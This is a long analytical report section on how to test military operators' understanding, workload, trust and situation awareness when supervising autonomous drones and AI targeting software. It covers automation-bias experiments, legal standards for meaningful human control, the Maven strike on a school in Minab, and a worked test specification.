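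In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon operational test office that wrote the test manual, to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. The Pentagon said the office had duplicated work and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The services' own test agencies still plan and run the tests, and their staff still sit beside the operators. But DOT&E approves the test plans for the largest programs and decides whether a program on its oversight list may depart from the manual. With half the staff, it will probably find it harder to notice when a plan treats the operator superficially.

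A separate Pentagon office oversees the responsible use of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

### Guidance for earlier tests, and the British approach

The Department of Defense published its guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems in September 2025, nine months after the manual. It is guidance, not a directive. The guidebook describes the available team measures as immature, so a program office can't simply take a threshold for operators' understanding from it.

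The guidebook also excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", such as software that recommends targets to an analyst, although the effect of such software depends entirely on how the analyst interprets its recommendations. Testers of these tools can instead use the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers AI-enabled systems more generally.

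Cognitive instrumentation is one of the methods the Department of Defense recommends for autonomous systems. Testers generally use the term for recording what the machine perceived and which options it considered. Such a record also helps in testing people, because a tester who asks the sergeant why the drone turned back needs to know the true reason to judge her answer.

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own rules, JSP 936, in November 2024 to put five ethical principles into practice. One principle requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers deliberately provide the means for this. It applies from the start of design, when the machine is still cheap to change, but the American manual is easier to test against because "predict", "recognise" and "react" describe things a tester can watch an operator do. Both documents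 leave individual projects to decide how much understanding is enough.

### Testing whether operators can predict the machine

The most direct test of a mental model is to have operators predict what the machine will do. A tester pauses a simulation just before the drone makes a decision, asks the operator what will happen next, and then lets the simulation run. The score is the share of correct predictions.

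That score can mislead if the machine usually does the same thing. Suppose the drone flies home in 16 of 20 scenarios and circles in the other four. An operator who always answers "it will fly home" scores 80 percent without understanding anything. Another operator who correctly predicts 13 of the 16 returns and three of the four circles also scores 80 percent. The tester can tell them apart by scoring each behaviour separately and averaging the results. The first operator then gets (100 + 0)/2 = 50 percent and the second gets (81 + 75)/2 = 78 percent.

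It also helps to ask operators how sure they are of their predictions. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, so an operator who is 95 percent sure and wrong gets 0.90, while one who is 60 percent sure and wrong gets 0.36. The difference matters in service because an operator who has doubts may check what the drone is doing, while one who is certain probably won't.

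Asking operators whether they understand the machine is a poor substitute for testing their understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, and then explain in detail how each one worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain.

But someone who can predict what an AI will do does not necessarily make good decisions with it. In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared two ways of testing an AI that judged how much fat a meal contained. Some participants predicted what the AI would decide, while others judged the fat content themselves with its help. The results of the prediction task did not predict the results of the real task, and participants' ratings of the AI did not predict how well they did with it. The participants were not trained operators, but the finding is a problem for any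 tester who relies on a quiz.

Testers should therefore also stage faults during missions and record the share that operators notice, the time from the start of each fault to the correct action, and how often operators intervene when nothing is wrong. This method comes closest to the manual's wording about recognising and reacting. Its main weakness is that operators who have seen one staged fault start looking for the next. Testers can reduce this effect by including many missions without faults, but that makes the test longer and more expensive.

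### Probing situation awareness

Mica Endsley developed the best-known test of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in the 1980s. A tester freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions about perception, understanding and projection. The sergeant might have to say which mode the drone is in, whether it is still searching, and whether it has enough fuel to stay until the convoy arrives. The tester compares her answers with the simulation's records and calculates the percentage correct.

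Critics object that this partly tests memory. An operator who can read the altitude from her screen in half a second has little reason to memorise it, so she will get a question about it wrong once the screen goes blank. Freezing the action also interrupts the job, and testers can't freeze a real aircraft.

In the 1990s, Francis Durso and colleagues proposed an alternative that keeps the screens on. In their Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, and she accepts it when she has time. The delay before she accepts indicates her workload. The time she then takes to answer correctly indicates her awareness, on the theory that an aware operator either knows the answer or knows where to look. However, the questions add to the operator's work. She is also likely to postpone them when she is busiest, so the tester gets the least information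 about her awareness at the most important moments.

Endsley reviewed 243 studies of the two methods in 2021. SAGAT detected differences between test conditions in 94 percent of cases and SPAM in 64 percent, and the two predicted performance about equally well. Endsley found little support for the criticism that SAGAT relies too much on memory. Endsley invented SAGAT, so an independent review would carry more weight.

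A bigger problem is that both methods predict performance only weakly. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues combined hundreds of results on situation awareness and performance and found an average correlation of only about 0.26, which means awareness scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. Operators can score poorly and still do well because they follow a sound procedure, or because the test covered things they didn't need to know. They can also score well but fail because they lack the skill or the time to act on what they know.

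A tester should therefore not pass or fail a system on probe scores alone. The scores are more useful for explaining a failure. If the sergeant doesn't take over when the drone turns towards the border, a question about its mode can show whether she missed the change or saw it and didn't realise what it meant. A brighter warning might fix the first problem, but the second needs a clearer explanation or better training.

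### What self-ratings measure

It is cheaper to ask operators to rate their own awareness. In a short version of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, they give scores from 1 to 7 for how well they understood the situation (U), how much it demanded of their attention (D) and how much attention they had to spare (S). The tester calculates

awareness = U − (D − S)

If the sergeant gives 6 for understanding, 5 for demand and 4 for spare attention, her score is 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. If she never noticed that the drone had changed mode, she may well give the same ratings, because she doesn't know what she missed. The formula also mixes awareness with workload, so a demanding mission lowers the score even if she follows everything that happens.

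The Pentagon's AI office warns in its 2024 guidance that self-reports capture only perceived awareness. A 1998 study by Endsley and colleagues supports this. They evaluated displays for fighter pilots using both SAGAT and a self-rating technique, and found no correlation between the two. The self-ratings were related to how confident the pilots felt. The tank platoon sergeant who fell asleep in the Army's simulator trial is an extreme example.

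Perceived awareness is still worth measuring, as long as testers don't treat it as actual awareness. An operator who rates her awareness highly but gets most of the probes wrong is unlikely to ask for help, and testers can identify such operators only if they collect both self-ratings and probe results.

### Rating workload

NASA's Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the most widely used questionnaire for workload. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six sources of workload from 0 to 100. She then goes through all 15 possible pairs of these sources and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she chooses a source is its weight. These ratings for one of the sergeant's missions are invented:

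| Source of workload | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Own performance (0 = perfect) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score is 970/15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average, which here is 290/6, or about 48. The gap is large because the sergeant's job involves almost no physical effort, and the plain average counts that low rating as much as any other. A requirement that mentions a NASA-TLX score therefore has to specify whether the score is weighted.

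The scale has no natural limit above which a person is overloaded. Rebecca Grier collected about 1,000 published scores in 2015 and found that half of them lay between roughly 37 and 60. Compared with those scores, the sergeant's weighted score is in the top quarter, while her plain average is unremarkable. But this only compares her with participants in other studies, whose tasks ranged from driving to air traffic control. A score of 65 might be acceptable for ten minutes but dangerous if the work lasts ten hours.

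Because operators fill in the form afterwards, one score may have to cover a long quiet period and a short crisis. If the sergeant spends 50 minutes waiting and ten minutes overwhelmed, she may give a moderate rating that fits neither. Testers can ask for ratings at shorter intervals, but this interrupts operators more often.

NASA-TLX works best for comparing two designs with the same crews and missions. A new display that lowers the workload ratings is probably an improvement if operators notice at least as many faults as before. If they notice fewer, the lower workload may be a sign of automation bias.

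### Rating trust and observing it

Researchers at IDA developed a short questionnaire called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020. Operators rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four statements concern how well they understand the system, including its capabilities and limitations, and the other five concern how well it performs, such as whether it is consistent. The tester averages the ratings for each group separately.

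Separate averages are useful because low scores for performance and understanding call for different remedies. A crew that gives a drone 6 for performance and 3 for understanding thinks it works well but can't explain it, and may need training. If the scores are reversed, the crew understands the drone well enough to see that it performs poorly, so engineers should improve it.

Neither average shows whether the trust is justified. Suppose two crews both rate performance at 6, but one crew's drone identifies 95 percent of trucks correctly and the other's only 60 percent. The second crew trusts its drone too much, but TOAST alone can't show that. An operator who doesn't notice the machine's errors can also fully agree with the TOAST statement about rarely being surprised by how the system responds.

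Testers can check whether trust is calibrated by recording how often operators accept correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. Two operators might give the same answers on TOAST but behave differently. Suppose one accepts 95 percent of the correct recommendations and 90 percent of the wrong ones, while the other accepts 90 percent and 20 percent. The first agrees with nearly everything, so her approval adds little protection. The second rejects four out of five wrong recommendations, but also rejects a few more correct ones.

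The Department of Defense manual's wording about "confidence" would allow a tester to use a questionnaire alone, which would be a mistake for any system that can hurt people. A high trust rating is a warning sign when the system does not deserve that trust, so testers cannot interpret the rating without knowing how often the system is right.

### Measuring the body instead

Questions interrupt operators, and ratings depend on operators' honesty and memory. Sensors might avoid both problems. The Department of Defense manual calls for quantitative "cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators" to inform development. These could measure eye movements, heart rate or brain activity.

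Feng Zhou, Jessie Yang and Joost de Winter tried to predict situation awareness in this way for drivers of partly automated cars. People watched short animated traffic scenes, as if the car had just asked them to take over, and then reconstructed where the other cars had been. The researchers trained software to predict how accurate these reconstructions were, mainly from where people had looked. Its predictions correlated at about 0.72 with the measured scores, accounting for roughly half of the variation.

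That is impressive for a method that needs no questions during the task. But the software learned from people's answers to a memory test, so its predictions will share any flaws in that test, such as reconstructions that depend too much on memory. Eye movements are also a more reliable measure of where someone looked than of what she understood. The sergeant can stare at the word that indicates the drone's mode and still not realise that the drone has abandoned its search. The software would also need retraining for another console, because which eye movements are useful depends on where the designer has put the information.

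For now, sensors are probably most useful for finding moments to examine more closely. If several operators stop looking at the fuel gauge whenever a radio message arrives, the tester can stage a fuel warning when a message arrives and see who responds.

### Whom to test

However good the measure of operators' understanding is, the result will be misleading if the wrong people take the test. The Pentagon's AI office tells testers not to use "golden crews", meaning hand-picked operators who are much better than the people who will use the system in service. Such crews may compensate for a confusing display so skilfully that nobody notices it is confusing. Program offices have an understandable reason to prefer them, since they make fewer mistakes and waste less time on an expensive range.

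A crew can become "golden", or more expert than a typical crew, during development even if nobody selected it for skill. Operators who have helped to test a drone for two years have seen most of its faults and may have discussed them with the engineers. They would score well on a prediction test that ordinary operators fail. The final test should therefore use crews who have had only the training that the service plans to give everyone. This rule would have excluded the swarm commanders at Fort Campbell, who belonged to the development team.

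Crews can also be too inexperienced, as in the test of Patriot's software upgrade. Testers can avoid this by recording each operator's training and recent practice and checking them against the planned standard before the test. If ordinary people still can't predict the machine's behaviour after the planned training, the program office needs to lengthen the training or simplify the machine.

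## Human control of AI-assisted targeting as a testable standard

Software now proposes targets that people review before an attack. Governments broadly agree that people must keep some control over weapons with autonomous functions, but disagree about what control means. Many proposals define it partly by what a person must know, notice or think about. Once someone has decided how well the person must perform, testers can check these conditions much as they check other operators' understanding.

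### Legal conditions about a person's thinking

The roboticist Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) derives conditions for human control from the difference between intuitive and deliberate thinking. Intuition tends to settle on one story and ignore missing evidence. A drone operator might mistake farm workers loading muckrakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles. She might see a man firing a gun and not look for the wolf he is shooting at. Deliberation can correct these errors if she has enough time.

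Sharkey therefore accepts a reviewer who chooses from a list of proposed targets only if the reviewer has time to deliberate on them. Sharkey rejects arrangements in which the reviewer merely approves a target the software has selected, or has limited time to veto it. One piece of evidence is Mary Cummings's experiment on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who approved the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

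Sharkey's guidelines end with five conditions for meaningful control, which a tester could translate roughly as follows:

| Sharkey's condition | What a tester could observe |
|---|---|
| Full awareness of the target area when the attack starts | Share of relevant facts, such as nearby civilians, that the operator reports correctly |
| Ability to perceive and react to changes since planning | Share of staged changes that she notices in time |
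| Active cognitive participation | Whether she opens the evidence, and how many wrong recommendations she rejects |
| Sufficient time to deliberate | How much her decisions improve when she has longer |
| A means of stopping the attack quickly | Seconds from her decision to the halt |

Nobody could pass a test of "full" awareness, so someone has to choose which facts matter and how many the operator may miss. "Sufficient" time is easier to define by experiment. Suppose reviewers reject 50 percent of wrong targets when they have 30 seconds, 80 percent with two minutes, 88 percent with five and 89 percent with ten. Giving them more than five minutes would then add little. If the standard were 95 percent, no amount of time would be sufficient, and they would need better evidence.

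Small differences in wording lead to different tests. Article 36, a British campaign group, has asked for a positive action by the operator, while Sharkey asks for active cognitive participation. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without thinking about the decision meets the first requirement but not the second.

The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgement", is looser than either and can vary with the weapon. That flexibility is useful for guns such as Phalanx, which Schraagen describes in *Bounded Autonomy* as a ship's last resort against incoming missiles. Operators set limits on speed and angle of approach, and the gun fires at whatever falls within them. Navies have had such guns for decades, but Sharkey's conditions would rule them out because no human can deliberate in the time available. However, a tester can't measure whether the level of judgement is "appropriate"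 until somebody defines the term for a particular weapon.

Control doesn't have to depend entirely on a person's attention during the attack. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three kinds of control: limits on the weapon itself, limits on where it may operate, and human supervision during use. If planners restrict a weapon to a stretch of open sea, its operator has fewer civilians to watch for. For supervision, Puscas considers an interface effective only if people can achieve their goals with it and have had adequate training. Like Zacharias and colleagues, Puscas warns that displays meant to explain the machine's reasoning can complicate the operator's job.

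*A Framework for Human Decision-Making Through the Lifecycle of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in Defense Applications*, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2024, covers human decisions throughout a system's life, not only at the moment of attack. For example, a reviewer of a single recommendation can't see whether developers trained the software on images from another country, so someone has to check that earlier.

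### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years working out an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The countries settled on the word "elaborate" because some of them objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

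A group of government experts adopted a set of elements for an instrument in September, and more than 70 states support that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

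On a narrow reading, this wording excludes software that only proposes targets, because a person still has to approve each attack. But the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it could cover any part of a network that is capable of contributing to such an attack, so it is unclear whether the new rules will apply to people who review targets.

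It is also unclear how far the rules will address cognition. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a May 2025 draft that told states to take measures against automation bias. In October 2026, the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* that phrases about human control and protection were no longer in the text. Even the 2025 wording did not set a level of automation bias that would count as a failure.

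### A façade of control

Cognitive systems engineers, who study how people and machines share work, have warned that vague standards could do harm. If a treaty demands sufficient time for deliberation but doesn't say how much, each government or manufacturer will choose its own figure. A weapon could then pass its legal review even though its operator only appears to control it, and she would still be responsible for attacks she could not realistically have prevented.

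In the proposed remedy, engineers first list the functions in an attack, such as finding candidates, checking for civilians and authorising fire, and record whether the person or the machine performs each one. They check that the person and the machine can each handle all their assigned functions together, not just one at a time, and that the two can cooperate as fast as the situation changes. They also compare authority with responsibility, to find cases where one party decides and another answers for the result.

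Suppose the software picks the candidates, chooses which three images to display and sets a two-minute deadline, while the reviewer is responsible for any mistake. The designer can see this mismatch in the list before anyone builds the system, and could let the reviewer call up other images and extend the deadline. A tester could then measure whether she does either when a recommendation is wrong.

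The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has objected that engineers' distinctions between kinds of autonomy are finer than a legal document needs. A treaty could state the principle and leave the figures to national test standards, but governments would then be choosing their own figures again. Requiring governments to publish them would at least make them harder to abuse. The engineers' method measures only whether a given division of work performs well, so legislators first have to answer the moral question of whether a person must make the decision to kill.

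### Changing an answer on a machine's advice

To set a threshold for reviewers, drafters would need to know how often people accept wrong recommendations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative, except that those from Russia and China included only urban adults.

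Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. They had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave advice, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had already been through extensive testing and training or was still going through it, and whether its advice was right.

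Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, based on knowledge, familiarity and experience. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat higher scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. They interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while those who know nothing are wary of it and those who know a lot judge it better.

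The measure doesn't quite support that interpretation, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean that experts resist bad advice, ignore good advice or both. A separate analysis is more encouraging. Among people who did badly in practice, those with more AI background also made better use of the advice, with accuracy in using it rising from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

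Many participants also had little reason to defend their first answer. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would give 2.5. Following an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive testing is reasonable for someone who can't tell the aircraft apart. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

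A service might still take the curve as a warning that a one-hour course on AI could make novices trust it more without making them more discerning. The experiment can't confirm this because it compared different people and didn't train any of them, but a trial could do so by testing the same reviewers before and after a course.

### Cadets at West Point

Evidence from military personnel is much scarcer. Some studies, such as a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko, have examined what US service members think of AI but not whether they catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

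The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets changed to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent. (Kahn and colleagues also give figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but those include rounds in which the AI was right.) The cadets made only 20 such mistakes, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their rate runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent. If a standard allowed reviewers to follow at most 5 percent of wrong recommendations, this sample couldn't show whether cadets meet it.

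Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education explains the difference. That is possible, but in the same analysis, people's background in AI did not significantly predict their mistakes. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians. They took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it. The analysis adjusted for practice scores but couldn't adjust for motivation or the year of the survey.

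The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random regardless of the description, so the cadets were responding to the description rather than to the adviser's performance. Soldiers who respond to such descriptions need the Pentagon's test reports to be accurate.

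Kahn and colleagues' finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds needs more caution. It would make undue distrust a far bigger problem than undue trust, but the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count almost certainly includes rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, and keeping the answer in those rounds isn't distrust.

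Too little trust in a system can also cause deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system, according to Kahn and colleagues. A standard for reviewers should therefore also measure how often they reject correct warnings.

In both experiments people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A target reviewer may see the software's recommendation first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent view. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that push people to think for themselves, including one that made them decide before seeing an AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance, although people liked them less. The cadets' 8 percent may therefore be too optimistic for reviewers who see the recommendation first, and testers should try both orders.

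### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines imagery and other data to help identify targets. Newsweek reported in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

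Although the deaths are established, the reasons for the strike remain unclear. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, but said a human makes the final decision.

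The three suggested causes would be different failures. If the intelligence was outdated and the screen didn't show its age, even a careful reviewer could have approved the target. If someone didn't act on a warning, they may have missed it or lacked the time or authority to respond. Over-reliance would mean that the reviewer could have found contrary evidence but didn't look for it. Palantir's statement doesn't rule out over-reliance, since people can trust software too much even when it works as intended.

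The pace of the strikes alone doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 20 people were each reviewing a different target at any moment, each would have had almost half an hour per target. If each target needed several people's approval in turn, each person would have had less time. The figure of 20 is only an illustration, taken from an earlier Army use of Maven. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

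Schraagen notes that choosing targets can involve hundreds of people over months, so people may also have done much of the work long before the day of the review. In that case, the reviewers' most important job that day was to notice what had changed since someone put a building on the list. Noticing such changes is Sharkey's second condition, and reviewers working quickly may miss them because an old entry looks as if it needs no more checking.

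### What the records would have to show

To judge the review of the Minab target, investigators would need to know when someone first proposed the target and how old the images were. They would also need to know what each reviewer saw, which evidence she opened, how long she spent on it and how many targets she had already reviewed on that shift. They would need a record of any warnings, including when each arrived and who received it. They would need the commanders' orders too, because Kahn and colleagues point out that if commanders instruct people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes aren't the individual's bias.

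Even a complete record of one strike can't show whether the reviews worked in general. The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it reveals very little. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers mistakenly reject 2 percent of the good ones:

| | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Good targets rejected | 19 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
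| Overall approval rate | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 40 |

The approval rates differ by three percentage points, but the careless reviewers approve four times as many wrong targets. An outsider who saw either rate but didn't know how often the software was wrong couldn't tell which kind of reviewer had produced it.

Testers can assess human control by inserting false targets into exercises that copy the real workload, screens and shift lengths, but nobody should insert them into a real campaign. Testers could also give a second team a random sample of past targets, without the software's recommendation or the first team's decision, and compare the two teams' decisions. The second team will make mistakes too, so investigators would have to resolve disagreements with evidence gathered later.

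None of these data appears to be public for Maven. Without them, a tester cannot judge how good the reviews were from the claim that a human made the final decision or the claim that people relied too much on AI.

### A simulated judgement of proportionality

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a correctly identified target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage that commanders anticipate. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a planner and an AI making this assessment together. In its imaginary case, a cyberattack would shut down a coastal city's air defences for an hour, but might also cut a hospital's data links and disrupt shipping control.

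The model tracks six quantities over an hour of planning: the planner's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness, the planner's trust, the AI's authority and the planner's workload. Authority, for example, changes according to this rule:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority at first rises by 0.18 per unit of time. Later, trust collapses and authority drops sharply. The simulated attack counts as proportionate for only 44 percent of the hour, and Maathuis and Cools conclude that the planners should delay, change or abandon it.

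These numbers don't appear to come from data. Maathuis and Cools give no source for the starting values or the weights, and they leave validation to future research. They consider the model effective because it behaves as they would expect from military doctrine, for instance by withdrawing authority from the AI when uncertainty is high. But the minus sign in the rule above already produces that behaviour.

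The equations also have problems that data might have exposed. With uncertainty at 0.35, the rule can't reduce authority by more than 0.0875 per unit of time, about half the initial rate of increase, unless trust or awareness falls below zero. The sharp drop must therefore come from negative values or from something the rule leaves out. Another equation is supposed to show that delegating work to the AI reduces the planner's workload. As printed, it subtracts the share of work the planner does by hand, so workload falls fastest when the planner delegates nothing.

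The result also depends on a questionable assumption about the law. In the model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so the advantage falls sharply when that authority does. But disabling the air defences would be worth just as much to the pilots whether a human or the AI had planned it.

Testers can still use the simulation to decide what to test. It predicts that the planners' trust in the AI may collapse faster than they can adjust its authority. Testers could give real planning teams the same case, reveal halfway through that the hospital has no backup link, and record how quickly they reconsider the AI's advice. They couldn't mark the final judgement right or wrong, because competent lawyers can disagree about whether harm is excessive, but they could check whether the planners knew about the hospital when they made that judgement.

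## A worked specification: from operator model to pass or fail

Suppose a service wants a sergeant and a corporal to supervise a group of unarmed surveillance drones. Each drone searches an area on its own and then needs someone to assign it another area. Either person can deal with any drone. The crew and all the numbers in its specification are imaginary, but a real program office could follow the same steps.

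### Deriving the four requirements

The cap on vehicles comes from the queueing model of the sergeant's drones, which predicts that one person can supervise up to four with no more than 5 percent of requests waiting over a minute. Two people who share a queue can meet that standard with up to 12, because either can help when the other is busy. But with 12 drones each would be busy 78 percent of the time, and the calculation assumes that both know every drone equally well. The program office therefore sets the cap at eight, which meets the standard even if they take four each and never help each other. One person supervising all eight would leave 28 percent of requests waiting over a minute, so the software must put four drones into a safe holding pattern before either of them leaves the console.

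According to the memory equations, repeating an alert every 10 seconds keeps an operator's chance of remembering it at 80 percent or more, so the specification requires that interval. If two people each independently forget one alert in five, both would forget only one in 25. But each may assume that the other is dealing with an alert, so the display must show who has accepted it.

The requirement for prediction starts from a list of situations in which the drone behaves unusually, because no equation predicts what the crew will believe about it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to make such a list while the system is still a design. Engineers draw the person's and the machine's activities side by side, each as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and mark where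 information passes between them. At each of these points they ask general questions about the machine's output. Does it change a lot when the input changes a little? Does it get worse gradually near the edge of the conditions it was designed for? They then work out what form each possible failure would take in the particular system and trace its causes and effects.

The example is a fictional AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If its recommendations are too hard to understand in time, controllers may start to ignore them or may accept them without understanding them. Testers should look for both reactions.

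The question about small changes might reveal that a drone near its fuel reserve switches back and forth between flying home and diverting to a closer airstrip. The question about the edge of its design conditions might reveal that a drone circles instead of flying home if it loses satellite navigation as well as its radio link. Larwood and colleagues intend their method to supplement human factors engineering, and they offer no evidence that it finds failures other methods miss. But the method needs only a diagram and some time, so a program office can use it long before there is a drone to test.

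The takeover requirement comes from the forgetting curve, which predicts that after 240 days without practice, an operator who trained in weekly sessions would perform only 62 percent of takeovers correctly. One crew member takes over the failed drone while the other supervises the remaining seven.

| Requirement | Measure | Threshold | Test condition | Crew's recent practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
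| A crew supervises at most eight drones | Requests answered correctly within 60 s | 95% | Eight drones, in busy and quiet missions | Supervised drones in the past 30 days |
| Alerts repeat every 10 s until someone accepts them | Alerts handled correctly | 95% | Both operators occupied for up to 60 s | Supervised drones in the past 30 days |
| The crew can predict the drone's behaviour at its limits | Correct predictions, scored separately for each behaviour | 90% | Simulation paused just before the drone decides | Supervised drones in the past 30 days |
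| The crew can take over a failed drone | Takeovers correct on the first attempt | 90% | Failure without warning while seven other drones fly | No takeover practice for 240 days |

All the crews come from the target audience, have had only the training the service plans to give everyone, and have not helped develop the drone.

### Choosing what to measure

The measures in the table look reasonable, but many reasonable-looking measures turn out to be useless. In the master's thesis *Application of the Augmented Operator Function Model for Developing Performance Metrics*, Paul (2013) tried to derive measures systematically from a model of the operator, in this case an analyst who watches surveillance video from aircraft. Paul interviewed three analysts who use a narrow camera view and observed four who use a sensor that covers a wide area. From this work, Paul built an operator function model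 for each of four missions, such as searching a route for roadside bombs. Each model is a diagram that breaks the mission down into goals, functions and actions. Tables then list the mental steps in each function, the mental resources those steps draw on and the conditions that make them harder.

Paul counted how often each item appeared. In the tracking part of one mission, long-term memory appeared 18 times, working memory 15 times and selective attention 12 times. The thesis proposes six measures based on the models, including the size of the area, how densely occupied it is, the analyst's confidence, and whether the analyst has to discard information before reporting.

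The counts are a reasonable guide to where analysts might need help, but they don't measure difficulty, because a trivial demand on memory counts as much as an overwhelming one. The size and density of the area describe the test rather than the analyst, so they belong among the test conditions. Three other experts corrected the diagrams, which checked the tasks but not the measures. Paul set no thresholds and left testing the measures to future work.

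*Selecting Measures to Evaluate Complex Sociotechnical Systems* (Crone, 2013) compares two ways of choosing measures, using a Black Hawk helicopter simulator at Australia's defence research organisation. The task-based method starts from the steps of the crew's job and suggests measures such as how long the captain takes to notice a threat symbol. The constraint-based method starts from whatever limits the work, regardless of the steps the crew takes, and suggests measures such as how long the helicopter is exposed to the enemy. Crone changed the range at which the helicopter's radar warning receiver could detect threats, then checked which of 67 measures showed a difference.

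Very few of the measures were sensitive to the change. With the existing display, 5 of the 42 constraint-based measures and none of the 25 task-based measures were. With a new display, 2 constraint-based measures and 1 task-based measure were. The difference between the methods was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = 0.07 and p = 0.88), but this doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because each experiment had only one crew of two people.

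The reasons for the failures are more useful to a tester than the comparison. According to Crone's tables, 51 of the 67 measures in the first experiment could not be tested. Some depended on an event that never happened or on something the simulator did not model. Others required an observer to know exactly when the captain began and finished a thought.

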